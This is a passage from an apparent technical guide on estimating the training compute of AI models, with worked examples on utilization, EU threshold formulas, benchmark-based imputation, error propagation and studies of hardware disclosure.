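Secondary sources such as *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) give 2.788 million GPU-hours, but that covers the whole project. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same 16-bit and 8-bit speeds. The result depends on which speed goes into the formula:

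| Peak speed used | Most the chips could have done | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 35% |
| FP8, 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 17% |

DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication in FP8, so the second row is closer to the tensor cores' actual utilization. The first row is easier to compare with other models. Either row gives the right compute for the run when its utilization is multiplied by its own peak, but using one row's utilization with the other's peak doubles or halves the result.

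Zhao and colleagues report 39% utilization against the BF16 peak. They count about 250 billion FLOP per token, more than the 222 billion from 6N, mainly because they include attention. Utilization rises to 44% if they also count the attention comparisons that causal masking makes unnecessary. So the published utilization for one run can be 17%, 35%, 39% or 44% without any of these figures being wrong.

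An outsider who didn't know DeepSeek's utilization might assume 30%. With the FP8 peak, that gives 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.7 times the actual figure. With the BF16 peak, it gives 2.8 × 10²⁴, only 13% too low, even though most of the arithmetic wasn't done in BF16. FP8 speeds up the multiplications but doesn't shorten most of the time chips spend waiting, so utilization falls when the peak doubles. Assumptions such as 30% come from 16-bit training, and they work best with a 16-bit peak. Erben and colleagues advise using the peak of the shortest format when a chip runs several tasks in different formats. Their advice is deliberately cautious, and they accept that it may overestimate compute.

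Developers of FP4 training face the same choice of denominator. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides by the BF16 peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and labels the result "BF16 MFU". This percentage can be used to compare the speed of FP4 and BF16 runs directly, but it isn't the share of FP4 capacity in use. The operation count also includes the masked half of attention, which makes the percentage about an eighth higher.

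### The EU formulas

The European Commission gives companies a version of each method. The hardware-based one is:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed and U the average utilization. (This N is different from the N in 6ND.) If the number of chips changes, the company applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If it uses several types of chip, H is the average of their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type.

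The architecture-based version multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each. For large dense transformers, the Commission allows 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Its definition of "large" mistakenly requires a parameter count well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. For a context of a million tokens, that is about 83,000 parameters, which any language model exceeds. The model's width should be compared with one-twelfth of the context instead, as shown by the attention correction T ÷ (12d), where T is the context length and d is the width.

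Companies may use any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, and they must document their assumptions. That margin is narrow for anyone who has to guess utilization. It is a share of the reported estimate, so assuming 40% utilization is good enough only if the true figure is between 28% and 52%. Most of the runs in the table above fall outside that range.

The Commission assumes 50% utilization in the examples it used to justify the threshold of 10²³ FLOP. One example is an image model that took 200,000 A100-hours to train. At 50% utilization and a rounded peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, its training compute is just over 10²³ FLOP. At 30%, it would be 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, well below the threshold.

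Another example is a language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 H100-hours, for which the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By 6ND, that much compute would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the highest number for any other model in the annex (36 trillion). With 36 trillion tokens, training would have taken 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, at 16% utilization. The Commission's estimate is therefore probably at least three times too high, which it could have found by quickly counting operations.

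*EngGPT2* shows how the choice could affect a real model. Its hours and measured utilization give about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold. At the Commission's 50%, the same hours would give 1.4 × 10²³, above it. (The developers treat the model as general-purpose anyway. The threshold is only an indication, and a capable model can qualify without reaching it.)

### The Thomson report

Thomson is a language model for law, tax and journalism from the information company Thomson Reuters. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how they built the large version by training an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, further on B200 GPUs. They estimated compute with the EU's hardware formula and a BF16 peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

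| Stage | Most the chips could have done | Assumed utilization | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 85% | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Preference training | 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 66% | 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 35% | 4.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 56% | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Total | 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 65% (implied) | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP |

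The run took about 88,000 B200-hours, including the time of 32 GPUs that scored the model's answers during reinforcement learning. At 30% utilization throughout, the total would be 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Chen and colleagues note that their total is 2.2 times as high, mostly because they used 85% utilization for continued pretraining.

They took the percentages from measurements on the smaller version of Thomson, but they don't define what they measured. The measurements for the two reinforcement learning stages also varied a lot, by 16.5 and 19.3 percentage points. They name 6PD as a cross-check, with P as the number of active parameters, but give no result, although the inputs are available: 17 billion active parameters and a budget of 200 billion tokens for continued pretraining.

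6 × 17 × 10⁹ × 200 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.0 × 10²² FLOP

This is about a twelfth of the hardware-based estimate for the stage and implies a utilization of 7%. Full recomputation would raise the hardware operations to only 9% of the peak, and attention adds few operations at the context length of 8,192 tokens.

The 85% figure doesn't fit the smaller model it came from either. Even if all 35 billion of that model's parameters had been used for every token, training on 200 billion tokens would have taken 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 43% of what the chips could have done in that stage. The model is a mixture of experts, so the true share must be much lower. The 85% is most likely the share of time in which the GPUs were active, as monitoring software reports it.

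Replacing only the pretraining estimate with the operation count halves the total, to about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If the other percentages have the same fault, the true figure is lower still. Chen and colleagues don't need an accurate utilization for their main legal conclusion, though. They compare their compute with the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and even at 100% utilization the chips couldn't have done a tenth of that. (None of these figures includes the original pretraining of Qwen3.5.)

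### Choosing between the methods

When developers disclose enough for both methods, the results usually agree. Epoch AI's original check found differences of at most 1.7 times. A later comparison of 23 models from its database, which Erben and colleagues reproduce, found a typical difference of 1.4 times. Which method to trust depends on what is missing or unusual:

| Situation | Better method |
|---|---|
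| A standard language model with known active parameters and tokens | Operation counting |
| A known design, but only a rumoured number of chips | Operation counting |
| A closed model with known chips and running time | Chip-time |
| An unusual architecture without a reliable formula | Chip-time, with measured utilization |
| Reinforcement learning with an unknown number of attempts | Chip-time, with a low utilization |
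| A rule that counts some techniques and exempts others | Operation counting |
| A check that a run stayed below a legal threshold | Chip-time at 100% utilization, if the result is below it |

Epoch AI prefers operation counting, while Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the chip-time method to regulators. An outsider like Epoch AI has to guess utilization, but a regulator can ask for it, and companies consider it less sensitive than their architecture or dataset. Cloud providers could also confirm how many chips a customer used. The chip-time method includes everything that ran on those chips, even steps that a formula might miss, but it can't separate two tasks that shared a chip. Thomson shows that a regulator would also have to ask how the company measured utilization.

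For the final figure, Erben and colleagues suggest the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which is always closer to the lower one. The choice of mean matters little when the estimates are close. For 1.0 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the harmonic mean is about 1.2 × 10²⁴. For Thomson's continued pretraining, it would be 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, a figure that neither method supports. It is nearly twice the operation count and less than a sixth of the hardware-based estimate. When two estimates differ by a factor of twelve, one of the inputs is almost certainly wrong, and averaging the estimates hides the error.

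## Estimating compute when little is disclosed, and stating the uncertainty

Developers of leading closed models often publish too little for analysts to count operations or use the chip-time method, despite appeals such as Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute*. Analysts then have to guess from the institution and the year, from reports about clusters and budgets, or from benchmark scores. These estimates can differ widely. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the estimate from cluster reports is about three times the estimate from benchmark scores.

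### Guessing from the institution and the year

When Epoch AI guesses a chip from the institution and the year, choosing the wrong generation typically changes the peak speed by a factor of about two.

If the institution gives no clue, an analyst can fall back on the yearly averages in Epoch AI's older guide, but the FP32 averages are as doubtful as the FP16 ones. The figures for 2012 and 2013 are both 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s, exactly the speed of the GTX 580, so they may reflect a single gaming card. Between 2018 and 2019 the FP32 average jumps sevenfold to 6.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, over four times what a V100 can do in FP32, probably because the FP32 column mistakenly includes speeds for matrix units. For a 2019 paper that says only "GPU", the V100's speed is a safer guess than the average.

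For their 2022 dataset, Sevilla and colleagues often had to guess the chip from the publication year, and they often assumed a utilization of 10%. If actual utilization was closer to 30%, the compute estimates based on that assumption are about three times too low.

An analyst can also guess a model's total compute from its place in a series, which is riskier. Each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. But OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI similarly estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, by reasoning that it was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and perhaps similar in scale to other companies' newest models.

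### Clusters, durations and budgets

Reports about a cluster are better evidence because they concern the actual training run. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI combined satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, with another analyst's estimate. Epoch AI thought training probably ran from May to September 2024.

| Input | 10th percentile | Midpoint (geometric mean) | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
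| H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |

Epoch used these figures to estimate cost. With an assumed utilization of 30%, they also give a compute estimate:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 86,400 s/day × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Sometimes only the cost is public. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars with a formula that also works in reverse:

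Training compute = spending ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At $2 per H100-hour, 30% utilization and the BF16 peak, $30 million buys 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $80 million buys 4.3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, which seems reasonable given how vague the phrase is. Epoch also estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on a known training cost and the prices of one cloud provider, Scaleway. If the computing price were 10% higher, that estimate would fall to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

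Reported spending may also cover more than the training run being estimated. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI spent $3 billion on "training compute" in 2024. At $2 per hour and 30% utilization, that would buy 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the figure above for GPT-4.5. Most of the money must have paid for experiments and other models, since final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending.

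A developer's total computing capacity sets an upper limit on the compute used in any one training run. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* covers the largest developers. The limit is loose because the same chips also run experiments and serve customers.

### Imputing compute from benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so a score can suggest how much compute a developer used. Epoch AI applied this idea to closed language models, mostly from 2024:

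1. Collect benchmark scores for models with known training compute and for the models in question.
2. Keep only the known models that are at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.
3. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to score against the logarithm of compute.
4. Read each curve backwards to find the compute that matches the closed model's score.
5. Take the median of the results across benchmarks.

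The second step matters because the closed models were probably more efficient than Llama 3. Curves fitted to less efficient models would overestimate the closed models' training compute.

A sigmoid for a four-option multiple-choice test can have this form:

Score = 25 + 75 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (log₁₀ C − m)))

The score starts at 25%, which is what random guessing gives, and approaches 100%. C is training compute, m sets the position of the curve's midpoint, and k sets its steepness. Solving for compute gives:

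log₁₀ C = m + (1 ÷ k) × ln((score − 25) ÷ (100 − score))

On an invented curve with m = 25 and k = 0.64, the score rises by 12 percentage points near the midpoint for each tenfold increase in compute. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports about the same slope on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Score | Imputed compute |
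|---|---|
| 67% | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 70% | 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 90% | 8.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 93% | 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Scoring three points higher on GPQA Diamond multiplies the compute estimate by 1.8 in the middle of the curve and by 4.2 near the top. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so chance can easily move a score by three points. Using many benchmarks reduces this noise. A benchmark is also useless for models that barely beat random guessing, which on GPQA Diamond includes most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

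To test the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute it knew and imputed their compute from the rest:

| Model left out | Known compute | Imputed compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.6× too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1× too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.9× too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.5× too low |
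| Whole Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.1× too low |
| Whole Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2× too high |
| Whole Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.2× too high |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is good for a method that needs no information about training. But Epoch wanted to find models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and in two of the seven rows the imputed figure is above that threshold although the known figure is below it.

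The test also probably understates the error for closed models. Every model in the table has public weights, but the method is mainly used for companies with private data and unpublished techniques. As a rough check, the imputed compute for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third of the cluster-based estimate. Both figures are uncertain, and the gap is within the range of errors in the test.

### When benchmark scores mislead

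Imputation treats any improvement in algorithms or data as extra compute. DeepSeek-V2's scores were high for the compute DeepSeek used, which probably explains the largest error in the table. The problem gets worse over time because developers keep finding more efficient methods. Epoch AI therefore didn't impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out after the models Epoch had used for the curves.

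Reinforcement learning is a more abrupt change. If it saves as much pretraining compute as Epoch AI estimates, old curves could overstate a reasoning model's compute almost tenfold. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which raises their scores without extra training, so Epoch doesn't use the method for them.

Distillation causes a similar error. Few developers say whether a larger model was involved in training, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't involve a larger or more expensive model. If so, distillation from a larger model can't have inflated its imputed figure of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

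Imputed figures can't be evidence of how compute affects benchmark scores. Each one comes from a curve that already relates the two, so including it would make the relationship look more regular than it is. Imputed figures also can't show how much more efficient a closed model is than the reference models, because the method assumes that their efficiency is similar. Epoch AI records the estimation method for each model so that users can filter these figures out.

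Image and video models have too few shared benchmarks for curve fitting. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's video model Sora was probably above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold because people preferred its videos to those of Meta's Movie Gen, which was slightly below the threshold, and because OpenAI had more computing power. This evidence is weaker than a fitted curve and supports only a judgement about whether a model is above the threshold.

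### GPT-4 and secondhand evidence

OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size, data or hardware when it released the model in March 2023. In July, Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published details that they had gathered from "many sources", none of whom they named in the article's introduction. The secondhand figures that circulated were about 25,000 A100s, 90 to 100 days and 32–36% utilization. Their midpoints give:

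25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 s/day × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI also worked from hardware and duration, and estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The close match adds no confidence if both calculations use the same leak. Patel and Wong also write that OpenAI wanted to scale up 100-fold from GPT-3, which would mean 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if "100-fold" refers to compute. This figure depends on different details, but it comes from the same article.

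The estimate is still plausible. Even at full speed for 100 days, 25,000 A100s could have done only 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a much higher figure would mean the reported chip count or duration was wrong. At 20% utilization, they would have done 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Other estimates now depend on Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch raised the figure to 1.0 × 10²⁵ because Inflection had reported that much for the weaker Inflection-2. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses GPT-4's training compute as a unit for measuring data centres. If GPT-4's true compute was twice Epoch's estimate, the largest data centre could do half as many such runs each month.

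### Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP builds on those for Grok 2 and Grok 3:

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2, training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Training time, available hardware and xAI's statements |
| Grok 3, training compute | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The same kinds of evidence |
| Grok 4, chip time | 246 million H100-hours | Grok 3's resources and an assumed scale-up |
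| Grok 4, chip | H100, SXM version | Assumption |
| Grok 4, price | $1.90–$2.20 per H100-hour | Assumed 90% interval |
| Grok 4, cost | $490 million | Chip time and price |

Elon Musk wrote that pretraining Grok 3 took ten times as much compute as Grok 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. The article inferred from the timing that the training used about 100,000 H100s. Ten times Epoch's figure for Grok 2 is 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third below Epoch's figure for Grok 3. Training after pretraining might account for part of the difference, but "10X" may also be a round number.

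Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. This ratio doesn't give an absolute amount unless we know how much Grok 3 used. If both models had the same pretraining compute, and Epoch's totals of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 were exact, the difference of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be nine times Grok 3's reinforcement learning compute. That stage would then have used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Grok 3 and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Grok 4. If Grok 4's total were instead 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, both estimates would halve.

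Epoch's figures for Grok 4 are also hard to reconcile with each other. At the BF16 peak, the most that the chips could have done in the estimated time is:

246 × 10⁶ h × 3,600 s/h × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies 57% utilization. Google reached 56.5% with LaMDA, but Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical for large runs. A lot of reinforcement learning would also make 57% less likely. At 30–40%, the same hours give 2.6–3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If xAI did most of the arithmetic in FP8, the implied utilization would be a plausible 29%, but the published account of the estimate doesn't mention number formats. Either the figure for hours is too low, the figure for compute is too high, xAI used FP8, or its utilization was unusually high.

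Epoch AI calculated the cost from rental prices and again from the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. Both calculations start from the same 246 million hours, so their agreement doesn't confirm the number of hours. Epoch acknowledges that xAI's statements are often vague and that the estimates are very uncertain. Its 2026 summary still gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

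### What the confidence grades mean

Epoch AI gives each record one of three grades, which correspond to 90% intervals:

| Grade | 90% interval for an estimate C | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | C ÷ 3 to 3 × C | Reported figures, or only utilization is a guess |
| Likely | C ÷ 10 to 10 × C | A further unknown, such as the number format |
| Speculative | C ÷ 31 to 31 × C | Mostly plausible ranges for unreported inputs |

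Each step from Confident to Likely to Speculative widens the margin of error by half an order of magnitude in each direction. Even for a Confident record, the top of the interval is nine times the bottom. If an estimate is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is below 10²⁵ is about 16% for a Confident record, 31% for a Likely one and 37% for a Speculative one.

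A record has a single grade for compute, parameters and dataset size, set by whichever is least certain. A model with well-documented chips and an unknown dataset could therefore have a poor grade even though its compute estimate is good.

The grades are also too coarse for some models. The documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate, which implies a range from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The top of that range is about ten times what the reported chips could have done at full speed, so anyone who trusts the leak has reason to use a narrower range.

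In its mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-4 "low-precision" and those for Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B "high-precision". The last two hardly deserve the same label, because Meta published the size and token count of Llama 3.1 405B, whereas the estimate for Grok 3 relies partly on Musk's statements. Of the 33 models on the list, 13 have estimates below 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threefold overestimate would mean they were below the threshold. Epoch couldn't rule out that another 22 models exceeded it.

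### How errors combine

Chip-time estimates multiply their inputs, so the errors multiply too. If three inputs could each be wrong by a factor of two, the worst case is a factor of eight. But independent errors rarely all point the same way. On a logarithmic scale they add like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

ln F = √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²)

Here f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the uncertainty factors for the inputs, all at the same confidence level, and F is the factor for the result. With three factors of two, F = 2^√3 ≈ 3.3. If one factor is ten instead of two, F is about 12, and better information about the other two inputs would reduce F only slightly.

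For GPT-4.5, the range for chips is a factor of 1.58 either side of the midpoint, and for duration it is a factor of 1.35. If utilization was between 20% and 45%, its range is a factor of 1.5. The combined factor is 2.0, which gives an 80% range of about 1.0–4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Multiplying all the low values together, and all the high values together, would give 0.6–6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too wide for an 80% range if the inputs are independent.

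The inputs to a compute estimate may not be independent. A single mistaken source could supply both the chip count and the duration, and an analyst may unconsciously choose a utilization that leads to the expected answer. Rounded ranges can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. The price range for Grok 4 extends only about 7% either side of its midpoint, but it does not reflect the much larger uncertainty in the hours.

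### From errors in compute to errors in dates

If training compute grows g-fold each year, an estimation error of a factor F equals ln F ÷ ln g years of growth. Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5× per year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

| Error in compute | At 4× per year | At 5× per year | At 6× per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2× (average benchmark error) | 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |
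| 3× (Confident) | 10 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 10× (Likely) | 20 months | 17 months | 15 months |
| 31× (Speculative) | 30 months | 26 months | 23 months |

A Speculative estimate therefore can't establish whether a developer is ahead of the trend or two years behind it. Dates of "firsts" are especially uncertain because they can depend on one model. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP is Grok 3, from February 2025. GPT-4.5 came out the same month, and whether it also exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP depends on whether its compute is estimated from its benchmark scores or its cluster.

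### Random errors and shared assumptions

A trend fitted to many models is more reliable than any of its points if the errors are independent. If each estimate has a 90% range of a factor of three, the average of ten estimates on a logarithmic scale has a range of a factor of about 1.4, and the average of 100 has one of 1.12. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for random error by refitting their trends 1,000 times on resampled data, multiplying each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. They chose a factor of two because their two estimation methods had differed by about that much on the same models.

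Averaging reduces uncertainty less when an estimate depends on only a few models. Epoch AI found that notable models' compute grew 4.1× a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. For the period since February 2022 alone, the estimate was 4.4×, but the interval was 1.5× to 11.8×. Including a few extreme models can also change the estimate. Growth at the frontier after about 2018 was 4.2× a year without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and 3.3× with them. Over five years, those rates compound to about 1,300-fold and 390-fold.

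Errors in shared assumptions are more dangerous than independent errors because collecting more models doesn't average them out. If every estimate is three times too high, the growth rate stays the same, but the estimated date for crossing any compute threshold is eight months too early. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. With that error corrected, the projection would reach the same number in about September 2027.

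An error in compute estimates that changes over time distorts the estimated growth rate. Suppose analysts assume 40% utilization throughout a five-year period, but the true figure falls steadily from 40% to 20%. If they measure growth of 5× a year, the true rate is about 4.4×. Analysts can also underestimate growth if they use published details for early models and infer compute from benchmark scores for later ones. If the inferred figures are three times too low by the end of five years, a measured rate of 5× a year corresponds to a true rate of about 6.2×.

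Resampling the models can't reveal either problem, because every resampled dataset contains the same mistake. In their study of spending, Denain and Wu assume that companies share the same utilization and chip prices, so in each of 50,000 simulations they draw one utilization and one price and apply them to all the models. Separate draws for each model would have let the errors cancel out and made the total look too certain. To estimate the uncertainty in a growth rate, the simulation would also need to vary the shared utilization from year to year, because a constant error doesn't affect the slope.

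## What documented training runs show about hardware use

A documented training run is good evidence that someone used a particular chip, but a poor guide to how widely people use it. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had linked 85 notable models to the A100 and only 24 to the H100, although the H100 has almost certainly outsold the A100.

### From a chip in use to a link in a database

A chip gains a linked notable model only after someone trains a model on it, the developer releases or announces that model, Epoch AI judges it notable, and someone publicly describes the training and names the hardware.

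The losses at each step multiply. Suppose developers train 1,000 models on a chip and release 10% of them. Of the released models, 5% are notable. Developers describe the training of 80% of the notable ones, and 40% of those descriptions name the chip. The expected number of linked models is:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.6

These rates are invented, but they show why the lack of a linked model is weak evidence that a chip wasn't used for training. If models pass each step independently, a chip used in 1,000 training runs still has about a 20% chance of having no linked model.

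Some models that use many chips are never released. Meta trains the recommendation models behind its feeds and advertising on thousands of GPUs and has no reason to publish them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites analysts who thought in mid-2025 that recommendation took 50–60% of Meta's GPUs.

The notability step favours some fields over others. A model can qualify by setting a record on a recognised benchmark, which suits language and vision models better than a company's internal forecasting model. Epoch AI also thinks its coverage of specialised areas such as audio generation is probably worse.

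One version of Epoch AI's database lists 3,731 models. It records the type of training hardware for 1,199 of them (32%), the number of chips for 23%, and the training time for 15%.

Even a complete list of training runs would leave out most chip use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and gave research a larger share in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, which suggests they used only about 5–10% of its total computing power that year.

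### A count of models is not a count of chips

In a count of models by chip type, each model counts once, whether its developer used one chip or thousands. MedBERT's developers used a single V100 for a week, or 168 chip-hours. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Related models inflate the counts further. Of the 65 models listed in Epoch AI's record for the 40 GB SXM A100, eight are sizes of Pythia, two are checkpoints of TinyLlama, and two are versions of GPT-4. Weighting each model by chip-hours would be fairer, but that requires the number of chips and the training time, and at most 15% of the records have both.

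Sales figures for the A100 and H100 show a very different pattern. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) outside China by October 2025. In the year to January 2023, when the A100 was NVIDIA's main AI chip, the company's revenue from AI computing was $11.3 billion. At the $10,000–15,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, that would equal sales of 0.75–1.1 million A100s.

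More documented models were trained on the A100 than on any other chip, probably partly because it came out more than two years before the H100. The H100's count may also be lower because large companies bought many of these chips and often don't name their hardware.

### The Hugging Face study

In June 2026, Francisco Ríos, Ian Reynolds and colleagues at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, published a study of how often developers of open-weight models disclose their training hardware. As far as they know, it was the first systematic study on this scale. They collected the model card, linked research paper and linked code repository, where these existed, for each of the 4,000 most downloaded models as of early May.

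A separate classifier searched each source for signs of a particular chip maker. A strong signal, such as CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for programming its GPUs, could be enough to identify the maker. When the classifier found only weaker signals, the system passed the evidence to a language model, which had to give a definite answer.

The researchers found evidence of NVIDIA hardware for 1,581 of the 3,876 models in the published results, and no recoverable evidence of any hardware for more than 40%. Most of the models with evidence of TPU use were Google's. Among well-known developers, only Zhipu AI had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

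Closed models are probably no better documented. Epoch AI's data include the training hardware for 38% of closed notable models, and the Hugging Face researchers point out that the share of developers who disclosed it themselves must be lower.

Their method is better at detecting which chips a model's software supports than which chips the developer trained the model on. The word "cuda" in a repository may come from a script for running the finished model, or from example code the developer copied. The chip may not even be NVIDIA's, because PyTorch uses the same name for AMD's GPUs. Yet the method treats CUDA as strong evidence and the name of a chip, such as "A100", as medium evidence. A statement that the developer trained on A100s is much better evidence of the training hardware than either.

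The signals for other makers have similar faults. The strong signals include Apple's Core ML, Intel's OpenVINO and Qualcomm's SNPE, which developers mainly use to run trained models on phones and computers. If someone trains a model on NVIDIA GPUs and converts it for the iPhone, the classifier could attribute it to Apple. Another strong signal, a JAX function for coordinating several machines, counts as evidence for Google's TPUs, although it also works with NVIDIA GPUs.

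A different risk is that when the language model has to choose with little evidence, its choice may depend on prior information about the developer, for instance that Google usually trains on TPUs.

The published method includes no error rate, but the code and data are public, so anyone can check a random sample by hand. Suppose a reviewer checked 100 of the models with NVIDIA signals and confirmed NVIDIA training hardware for 80. The estimated number of correct NVIDIA classifications would fall from 1,581 to about 1,265, or 33% of all the models. The 80% figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

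### Bounds on NVIDIA's share

The 1,581 models with NVIDIA signals are 41% of the total. That is NVIDIA's minimum share if every signal is correct. To find the maximum, take the group without a signal as exactly 40%, or about 1,550 models, and suppose that developers trained all of them on NVIDIA chips:

(1,581 + 1,550) ÷ 3,876 ≈ 81%

Between these limits, the answer depends on how common NVIDIA chips are among the models without a signal:

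| NVIDIA's share of models without a signal | NVIDIA's share of all models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 41% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 68% | 68% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 81% |

Leaving out the unknown models gives a single figure:

1,581 ÷ (3,876 − 1,550) ≈ 68%

This is NVIDIA's share among models with a detectable signal. It matches NVIDIA's share of all 3,876 models only if developers are equally likely to leave a signal whichever chip they use. The true share is 59% if NVIDIA users are 1.5 times as likely as users of other chips to leave one, and 76% if users of other chips are 1.5 times as likely as NVIDIA users.

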